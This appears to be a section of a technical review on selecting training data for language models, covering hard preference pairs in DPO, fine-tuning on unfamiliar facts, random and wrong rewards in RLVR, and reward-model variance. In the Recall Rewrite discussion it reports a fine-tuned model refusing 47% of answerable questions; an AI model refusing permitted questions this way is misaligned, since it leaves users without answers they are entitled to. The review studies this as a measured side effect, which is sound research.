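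*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) does nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. It computes each pair's implicit reward margin with a model that has already been through preference training, keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and trains a different model on them. Its argument that training steps are largest for pairs with margins near zero assumes that no margin is negative. But it ranks pairs by the signed value, so the pairs it selects first are those whose labels the scoring model contradicts most strongly.

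Across four datasets, training on the selected pairs gave length-corrected win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10% of the pairs. This advantage is small, because the benchmark's standard error is often about one point, but it appeared on every dataset. The selected pairs clearly beat the full data on two datasets and roughly matched it on the other two. On one of the datasets where they clearly won, a random 10% also beat the full data, so part of the gain probably comes from using less data.

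### How far do the studies disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions.

| Study | A pair is hard if | Source of the score | Treatment of hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The margin is small or negative | Copies of the learner trained on other pairs | Drop the hardest half |
| Qi and colleagues | The margin is small or negative | A different, already aligned model | Train only on the hardest 10% |
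| Pang and colleagues | The two ratings are close | Language model ratings supplied with the data | Use SFT on the chosen answer |
| Lin and colleagues | The reward scores are close | A reward model trained on the same data | Drop the hardest 40% to 60% |
| Razin and colleagues | The answers have similar internal representations | The model to be trained | Drop the most similar pairs |

Pang and colleagues' hardest pairs are mostly ties. In one, both answers are rated 8 and fill a blank with "infuse", differing only by a preposition. SFT can use such a pair because it only needs the chosen answer to be good. By contrast, in the two mislabelled pairs among Gao and colleagues' hardest examples, one answer was clearly better but the other was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4's rating gaps overlapped heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups. Both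 studies can therefore be right about their own hard pairs.

Other work considers only the difficulty of the prompt. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 study of preference datasets, links harder prompts to stronger alignment. This is compatible with dropping hard pairs, because a hard prompt can have one obviously better answer.

The conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both groups rank pairs by the same kind of quantity but keep opposite ends of the ranking. However, their experiments don't directly compare the two methods. Qi and colleagues list Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, as a baseline, but their description of it as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty doesn't match the method. They also gave every method only 10% of the data.

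Qi and colleagues' reward-model results support the view that hard labels are mostly correct. Reward models trained only on the hardest 10% of pairs picked the better answer 71% to 76% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. If most of those labels had been wrong, accuracy should have fallen below 50%. Lin and colleagues did get accuracy below 50% when they trained on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps in Anthropic-HH, whereas Qi and colleagues' selection from Anthropic's data reached 70.5%. The two studies used different scoring models and tests, but whether the labels in a "hard" group are mostly right or mostly wrong seems to depend heavily on which model ranks the pairs.

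Huang and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity with a pair from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, and the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the policy's signed margin from the reward gap gives 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, which would rank this mislabelled pair among the most useful training data. They therefore subtract the absolute values, which gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. This protects the policy from a bad label. But if the reward model had been right and the policy confidently wrong, the score would also have been 0.7, and the policy would have missed a needed correction.

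### Which filters hold up across models and methods?

Yeh and Li's benchmark gives the broadest comparison, covering 13 filters but not Selective DPO. The main measure is the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. They also report how often the trained model won or tied, but counting ties makes a rate above 50% easy to reach.

Removing pairs by majority vote of six reward models worked best, producing the highest average score on all four datasets with Llama-3-8B and DPO. Yeh and Li then repeated the test with seven other training methods, and the filter beat the uncleaned data in 30 of the 32 combinations of method and dataset. With DPO and five different base models, it beat the uncleaned data in 15 of 20 combinations. Keeping only the most complex prompts, another strong filter in the first test, did so in 10 of those 20.

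The filter most like Selective DPO trains eight reward models on the dataset and removes the pairs with the lowest average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the average score at every share of pairs tried, from 10% to 40%. On the other three datasets, it gave modest gains at only some of the shares. So it seems safer to filter with a group of outside reward models than with models trained on the data they are supposed to check.

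The voters and the final evaluator are all reward models, though, and may make similar mistakes. Yeh and Li used a separate evaluator and checked a sample of the GPT-4o verdicts against human judgments, which reduces this concern. They acknowledge that without verified labels, they can't count how many correct pairs each filter removed.

### Safety and truthfulness

The clearest safety benefit comes from removing pairs whose two answers are too similar. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers, as measured by CHES score, prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The same filter may not help with general chat. In Pang and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback,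 it lowered the length-corrected win rate whether they kept 50% or 90% of the pairs.

Lin and colleagues found that dropping pairs with small reward gaps made the final policies more harmless and more helpful, according to GPT-4. For a policy based on Mistral-7B, the harmlessness win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.4%. They report results for the share of data that worked best for each model, which probably overstates the benefit. Sycophancy and other risk scores fluctuated considerably but didn't get worse overall. Keeping less than about half of the data reduced performance, and they suggest that the reward model then learned "a relatively simplified preference".

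Keeping hard pairs can also raise safety scores. Across the four datasets, Qi and colleagues' reward models scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on RewardBench's safety questions than models trained on the full data. They scored lower on reasoning with every dataset, by 22 points in one case.

The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In Gao and colleagues' results, Selective DPO scored 1.2 to 2.3 points below ordinary DPO for three models and 2.9 points above it for Qwen-2.5-7B. Pang and colleagues found a drop of 7.2 points for Mistral-7B and a rise of 0.5 for Llama-3-8B. For Mistral, keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score from 52.0% to 57.2%, above ordinary DPO's 53.1%, so the effect may depend heavily on how many pairs the developer keeps. None of these experiments recorded whether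 the dropped labels were true, and testing that directly requires hard examples whose truth is known in advance.

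## True facts that make a fine-tuned model less accurate

When a model struggles with a preference pair, it is often unclear whether the label is wrong or the model is weak. Factual questions, such as the capital of a country, mostly avoid this problem because researchers can look up the answers. They can then train a model on answers they know to be true and measure whether its accuracy rises or falls.

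### The original experiment

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this test on a model from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their data came from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions and answers built from Wikidata. Before any training, they asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the pairs into four categories:

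- **HighlyKnown:** the model's top answer is right with every prompt.
- **MaybeKnown:** the top answer is right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- **WeaklyKnown:** the top answer is never right, but the right answer sometimes appears when the model samples less likely ones.
- **Unknown:** the right answer never appears.

They then varied the share of Unknown pairs in the fine-tuning data and tested each model on other questions. The models learned Unknown pairs much more slowly than the rest, and their accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many Unknown pairs they had learned. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data, instead of training for 50, avoided most of this decline because the models had not yet learned most of the Unknown pairs. Replacing the answers in Unknown pairs with "I don't know" also largely prevented it.

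MaybeKnown was the best single category to train on. HighlyKnown pairs are the easiest to learn, but a model trained only on them did worse on questions it only partly knew.

### Later and larger models

The 2024 experiment used a single model, but several groups have since repeated it on others. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 of them, so that they could control what it knew. They then fine-tuned it on questions about familiar and unfamiliar people. After three passes through the questions, the model answered over 95% of the familiar ones correctly but only about half of the unfamiliar ones. It took about 20 passes to get above 95% on the unfamiliar ones too.

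In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy using real facts. They fine-tuned the same small model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown pairs, and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on the known pairs alone, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending at 85% to 86% with the new facts and 95% to 97% without them.

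The largest models in these studies had 70 billion parameters. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Ye, Yang and colleagues grouped facts by how often each model already completed them correctly, then fine-tuned the models on 1,920 facts from one group at a time. The table gives accuracy on test questions about the same topics, averaged with equal weight over five levels of prior knowledge.

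| How often the model already got the training facts right | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Up to 25% of attempts | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 54.9% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Partly known facts gave the best result for both models, as they had in 2024. The gap between the best and worst groups was slightly larger for the 70B model on these topics (14 points versus 12) but smaller on unrelated topics (5 points versus 7). This comparison is rough because each model has its own grouping of the facts. Unknown facts don't explain all of the damage, because accuracy peaked at 240 training examples whichever group the examples came from.

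Dang and colleagues found large losses in a 32B model as well. When all the training questions of one type, such as birth years, were about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on the same type of question about familiar people fell by 74% in relative terms after one pass through the data. The loss was 81% for an 8B model and 52% for the 1.5B model, which was trained with a higher learning rate.

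The 2024 result still holds for ordinary fine-tuning and seems to apply to larger models too. These experiments didn't include today's leading models, which would already have learned many of the facts that were new to the smaller ones.

### How selection would treat the new facts

A developer could run the keep-or-drop loop on Kaplan and colleagues' 16,000 pairs, with accuracy on the held-out questions as the utility function. A model fine-tuned on the full dataset scores 0.780, and one fine-tuned on only the known half scores 0.958. The 8,000 unknown answers therefore have a combined value of −0.178, so the loop would drop them, even though they are as true as the answers it would keep.

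The score also depends on when the developer measures it. After one or two passes the model has barely begun to learn the unknown answers, so they would look almost harmless. Scores from a short trial run could badly understate the effect of the same data in a longer run.

The held-out questions also don't measure what the model gained. By the end of training, it could answer 94.6% of the unknown training questions, which amounts to about 7,570 new facts. The 17.8-point loss would cancel this gain if it applied evenly to about 42,500 facts the model had known well. A language model probably knows far more than that, but the loss is not evenly spread, so it is hard to say whether the model ended up knowing more or less. A developer who added the new facts to the validation set could get a very different score for the same data.

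The Unknown category includes every question the model never answers correctly, whether it has no idea or consistently gives the same wrong answer. A filter that drops Unknown pairs would therefore also drop corrections to the model's most consistent mistakes. As with hard preference pairs, the developer would be removing feedback where it is most needed.

### The case for dropping them anyway

Training on true labels can make a model less truthful, meaning that a larger share of its claims are false. This can happen if the model learns to give confident answers on subjects it has little information about. A developer might reasonably care more about the model's truthfulness than about the accuracy of the labels.

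Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on 3,468 human-written answers to ordinary requests. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works on single claims instead of whole answers:

1. Split each answer into separate claims, and have a stronger model write five questions about each factual claim.
2. Have the untrained model answer every question twice.
3. Count a claim as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one.
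4. Have the stronger model rewrite the answer without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little remains.

For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known. One copy of the model was then fine-tuned on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones. Both copies wrote short biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and an automatic fact-checker looked for evidence for each claim. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the reported percentages.

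| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Other subjects: supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Other subjects: unsupported claims | about 2,460 | about 1,160 |
| Other subjects: refusals | 2 | 55 |

In the biographies, the second model made about half as many supported claims and less than a quarter as many unsupported ones. That seems like a good trade when a false statement could hurt someone, but a worse one when the user can easily check the answer.

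Much of the improvement came from refusals. Becker and colleagues also built training sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the factual claims were known, with the same number of refusals in each. As the known share increased, the supported share of claims in the biographies went from 39.1% to 39.5% to 51.8%, and the model refused 4, 13 and 214 times. Going from 0% to 50% known claims therefore made little difference. Perhaps the model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions only when the training data no longer contained confident answers to them.

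The refusals weren't well targeted, however. On one test that mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones about invented things, the model trained on rewritten answers refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51%. Its reported precision implies that it also refused 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%.

The other argument for dropping unknown facts is that developers have better ways to supply them. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, or further pre-training on text that contains the facts. Fine-tuning datasets are small, and a model usually needs to see a fact in many contexts to learn it reliably. This argument is strong for facts such as birth dates and capitals, which a system can look up. It is weaker for feedback that teaches judgment, such as how to tell when a flattering answer is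 misleading, because often no document settles the matter.

Filtering by what the model knows also doesn't remove errors that the model shares with the human writer. If the writer states a common misconception and the model consistently states it too, Recall Rewrite counts the claim as known and keeps it.

### Keeping the facts without the damage

The strongest argument against dropping the facts is that a different training method avoids most of the harm. To find the cause of the harm, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as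 the names became more realistic.

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Let k be the vector for a subject and u the vector for an answer. A training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, while the same fact about a random identifier hardly affects Milan. The truth of the new fact appears nowhere in the formula. The account is simplified, and it predicts which facts will do more damage rather than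 how much.

Dang and colleagues found that learning unfamiliar facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in a question. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, whether or not their meanings were similar.

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known pairs, freeze a copy, and train on all the pairs with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before, within 1.5 points, while accuracy on known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak.

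Their results for all levels of prior knowledge let readers compare this with dropping the unknown facts. The bottom row is an average weighted by each category's share of the questions, with the Unknown questions (the remaining 16%) counted as wrong.

| Held-out questions | Share | All facts, ordinary training | Known facts only | All facts, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 47% | 80% | 95% | 92% |
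| MaybeKnown | 32% | 43% | 60% | 58% |
| WeaklyKnown | 5% | 14% | 4–5% | 13% |
| **Weighted total** | | **52%** | **64%** | **62%** |

Dropping the unknown facts gives the highest score, but only by about two points, and the model trained with self-distillation has also learned most of 8,000 new facts. Training only on HighlyKnown pairs made the model much worse at recalling facts it barely knew. This loss is easy to miss because these facts are rare.

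The order of the data can change the result. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts first and familiar ones last, with the familiar facts making up 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same data shuffled. Undoing part of the training also helps. Ye and colleagues reset the 40% of parameters that had changed most in the 8B model they had trained on never-known facts, which raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%.

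The problem also looks milder in ordinary instruction data, where new facts are mixed with other content. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and accuracy on known facts fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%, and an LLM judge also rated the model's answers slightly higher. If a set of true answers scores poorly, a developer should therefore try changing the training method before discarding the answers.

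## Random and wrong rewards that raise test scores

A model's test score can fall after training on true answers and rise after training on random rewards. The evidence on random rewards comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train models on maths and code. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Because the program avoids the errors of a learned reward model, its rewards are some of the most accurate oversight data available.

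Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

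### Large gains from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths, under six different reward rules. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 maths problems.

| Reward rule | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
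| One problem | it is right, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised test scores almost three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also raised scores, though at different speeds.

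Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect rewards still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong labels were close to the truth. The model also had to state a clear final answer to earn any reward.

The gains depended heavily on the test and the model. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a hard school competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other reward rules, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. When Shao and colleagues trained models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, random and incorrect rewards mostly left accuracy flat or reduced it. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

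### What the model could already do

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed far below its ability before training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and made up the output. These answers were still correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy on each kind of answer had not changed, this shift alone would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase of about 10 points is roughly half of the observed gain.

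Shao and colleagues tested this by making models begin every answer with a promise to use Python. Without any training, this raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. They also trained the Qwen model while withholding rewards from any answer containing Python. The gain from format rewards disappeared, but on MATH-500 the gain from incorrect rewards remained, so code can't be the only habit that matters. Another may be avoiding repetition, since the Qwen model tended to repeat itself.

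Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, nearly as high as after training with random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

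Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many of these results are partly due to poor baselines. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and found that most of the papers had significantly underreported the starting scores. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. This is a strong objection to the claim that random rewards teach reasoning. But the rewards can still distort data selection, because a developer who starts from the same poor baseline would see the same misleading gain.

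### Does clipping create the signal?

With random rewards, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average of

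min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is 0.2.

Once ρ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down, so random rewards have a net downward effect. Below 0.8, the reverse happens. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many rounds, this asymmetry should strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

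Experiments disagree on whether the gains depend on clipping. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain on average, although some unclipped runs reached high accuracy. Two of these methods also cut the number of training updates by a factor of eight. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran repeated trials on the same model and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

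Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than their experiments because it ignores direction. Even a small consistent bias accumulates over many updates, while random pushes tend to cancel. Still, both groups saw unclipped runs improve, so clipping probably isn't necessary for the effect. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still presents clipping as the explanation, and the disagreement is unresolved.

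### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the simpler explanation that Qwen had seen the test problems during pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% and 2.4% of the time. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

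This is compelling evidence of contamination, meaning that test material was in the training data. To test whether contamination also caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Because an exact match on a long decimal is rare, they gave partial credit for close answers.

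Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the model trained on them eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced unstable gains that were at most marginal on five-step problems and mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Inverting the rewards, so that the worst answers earned the most, quickly destroyed performance.

However, the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in requiring long chains of exact calculation, which were difficult for the model. Random rewards might therefore have failed to raise scores because the task was unfamiliar.

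In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the trained models. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen, but the full text, including the questions, became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original and traced the recovered answers mainly to the middle layers. They could raise or lower performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

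These interventions are better evidence than correlations alone, and they make it more likely that recall contributed to the gains on MATH-500. But the analysis treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had, so they don't think memorisation explains every gain.

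### Strong models and familiar tasks

Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters more than contamination. Base Llama models got worse with random rewards, but a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then training became unstable and the score collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't show similar gains.

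The smaller model's failure suggests that contamination isn't sufficient. Chen and colleagues report that the improved Llama model's base model and teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500, so the improved model doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues' mathematical explanation for why strong models benefit from random rewards is also incomplete. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are correct. With correct rewards, the amounts by which these answers' rewards exceed the group mean add up to n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues prove that random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, and they point out that the loss shrinks as a strong model gets more answers right. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct.

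But the average loss always equals the entire signal, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct. The formula can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

The best evidence that random rewards can work without contamination comes from another group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Mirage or Method?*). They propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at the type of task, which they measure by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They trained a general-purpose Qwen model and a Llama model on maths and logic problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, the Operation questions from KOR-Bench (a reasoning benchmark), and BBH (a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks).

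| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
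| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% | 30.2% |

Neither model could complete any Operation questions from partial prompts, yet random rewards improved both models about half as much as correct ones did. On BBH, which the study classes as less familiar, random rewards made both models worse. Contamination therefore can't explain every gain from random rewards, though it could still explain much of the gain on MATH-500.

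The rival accounts all hold that training strengthens something the model could already do. They disagree mainly about whether that is recalling an answer, writing code or reasoning in general. Shao and colleagues now state that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their 2025 version had described the same training as eliciting strong mathematical reasoning.

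### Worked solutions with wrong answers

Wrong labels can also be useful in supervised fine-tuning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained on long worked solutions with wrong final answers did almost as well as one trained on correct solutions. Shuffling or deleting the reasoning steps hurt performance much more.

This result is less puzzling than the one for random rewards. A solution with one arithmetic mistake can still contain many good steps, and the model can learn from them how to break up a problem or check its work. A developer who wants better reasoning might reasonably keep such examples, but a high score wouldn't show that their answers were right.

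### Controls for data selection

The keep-or-drop loop would handle these rewards badly. Suppose a developer scores three sources of feedback by how much each one improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. One source checks answers correctly and scores 29.1, one assigns rewards at random and scores 21.4, and one checks only the format and scores 13.8. A rule that keeps every source that improves the model would keep all three, and a developer who could keep only two would choose the random rewards over the format check.

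A developer can expose the problem with a random-label baseline by training in the same way on a copy of the dataset with random labels, then subtracting the resulting gain from the original dataset's gain. For preference pairs, the developer randomly chooses which answer to mark as better. After the subtraction, the correct source scores 7.7, the random one zero and the format check −7.6. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends baselines of this kind. They should include several runs, because the results of random training vary a lot.

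Using random rewards as the baseline also makes the two models in *Mirage or Method?* look more alike. Correct rewards beat random ones on MATH-500 by 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. Measured from the models' scores before training, the gains from correct rewards were 30.2 points for Qwen and only 6.1 for Llama, which suggests that the feedback was far more valuable for Qwen. Correct rewards beat random ones in all six rows of the table.

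Real labels can beat random ones without being right, because they only need to contain information that raises the test score. The hurried raters in the earlier worked example always preferred the longer answer, but their labels would easily beat random ones on a validation set they had labelled themselves.

Fresh test problems help with contamination, but a model that has never seen the exact question may still have learned the procedure well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to probe what models can do, makes this point about its own generated arithmetic problems. The study also scores correct numbers separately from correct formatting, which helps distinguish gains in accuracy from gains in formatting. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model given its best simple prompt serves a similar purpose.

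A second model family is useful because it probably has different tendencies and has memorised different material, but a different name doesn't guarantee this. The Llama model that improved in Chen and colleagues' experiments had learned from another model's outputs, and Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A developer should therefore choose a second model with different training data, and check both models for memorised test problems before comparing their scores.

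## Accurate reward models that train slowly

A better test would prevent many of the misleading gains from random rewards. But a developer with a perfect test could still choose the wrong feedback, because a short training run mainly shows how quickly the feedback improves the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy far more slowly than one that ranks most answers wrongly.

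### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward, the score that captures what the developer actually wants. Its reward variance measures how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt:

variance = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)², summed over all answers y.

π(y) is the probability that the policy generates y, r(y) is the reward for y, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The variance equals half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn from the policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but leaves accuracy unchanged.

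Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and a developer has two reward models. The narrow one scores the answers close together and the wide one scores them far apart.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Narrow reward model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Wide reward model | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The narrow model orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average reward is 0.008 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.012² + 0.4 × 0.002² + 0.4 × 0.008² = 0.000056. The wide model orders only one pair correctly, placing B above C, so its accuracy is 33%. Its average reward is 0.44 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.44² + 0.4 × 0.56² + 0.4 × 0.34² = 0.21, nearly 3,800 times the narrow model's variance.

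If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, training changes the number for y at a rate of π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). Under this rule, the policy's average true reward at first rises at a rate of 0.0021 with the narrow model and 0.106 with the wide one, about 51 times as fast. With enough training, the policy settles on A (true reward 1) under the narrow model and B (true reward 0.8) under the wide one.

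### Two theorems about speed

The first theorem gives a minimum training time. For the policy's average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount, training must last at least

t ≥ c · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts. The factor c depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the maximum answer length, and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used for training.

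The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small, the parameters barely move, and training is slow. The theorem doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast.

The second theorem compares two reward models. For any starting policy π, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. Its scores all fall in a tiny range, like the narrow model's. There is also a very inaccurate reward model with which training produces the same gain in time at most on the order of 1/π(y\*), where y\* is an answer good enough to provide the gain. This model gives y\* a reward of 1 and every other answer much less, and it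 puts nearly all the other answers in the wrong order. With n possible answers, its accuracy is at most 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 answers.

The inaccurate model works because almost all its errors are among answers that training will make rarer anyway. It still has to rank a good answer first, and if the policy almost never writes that answer, training will be slow with this model too. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

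Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but the second assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt, so learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar ones.

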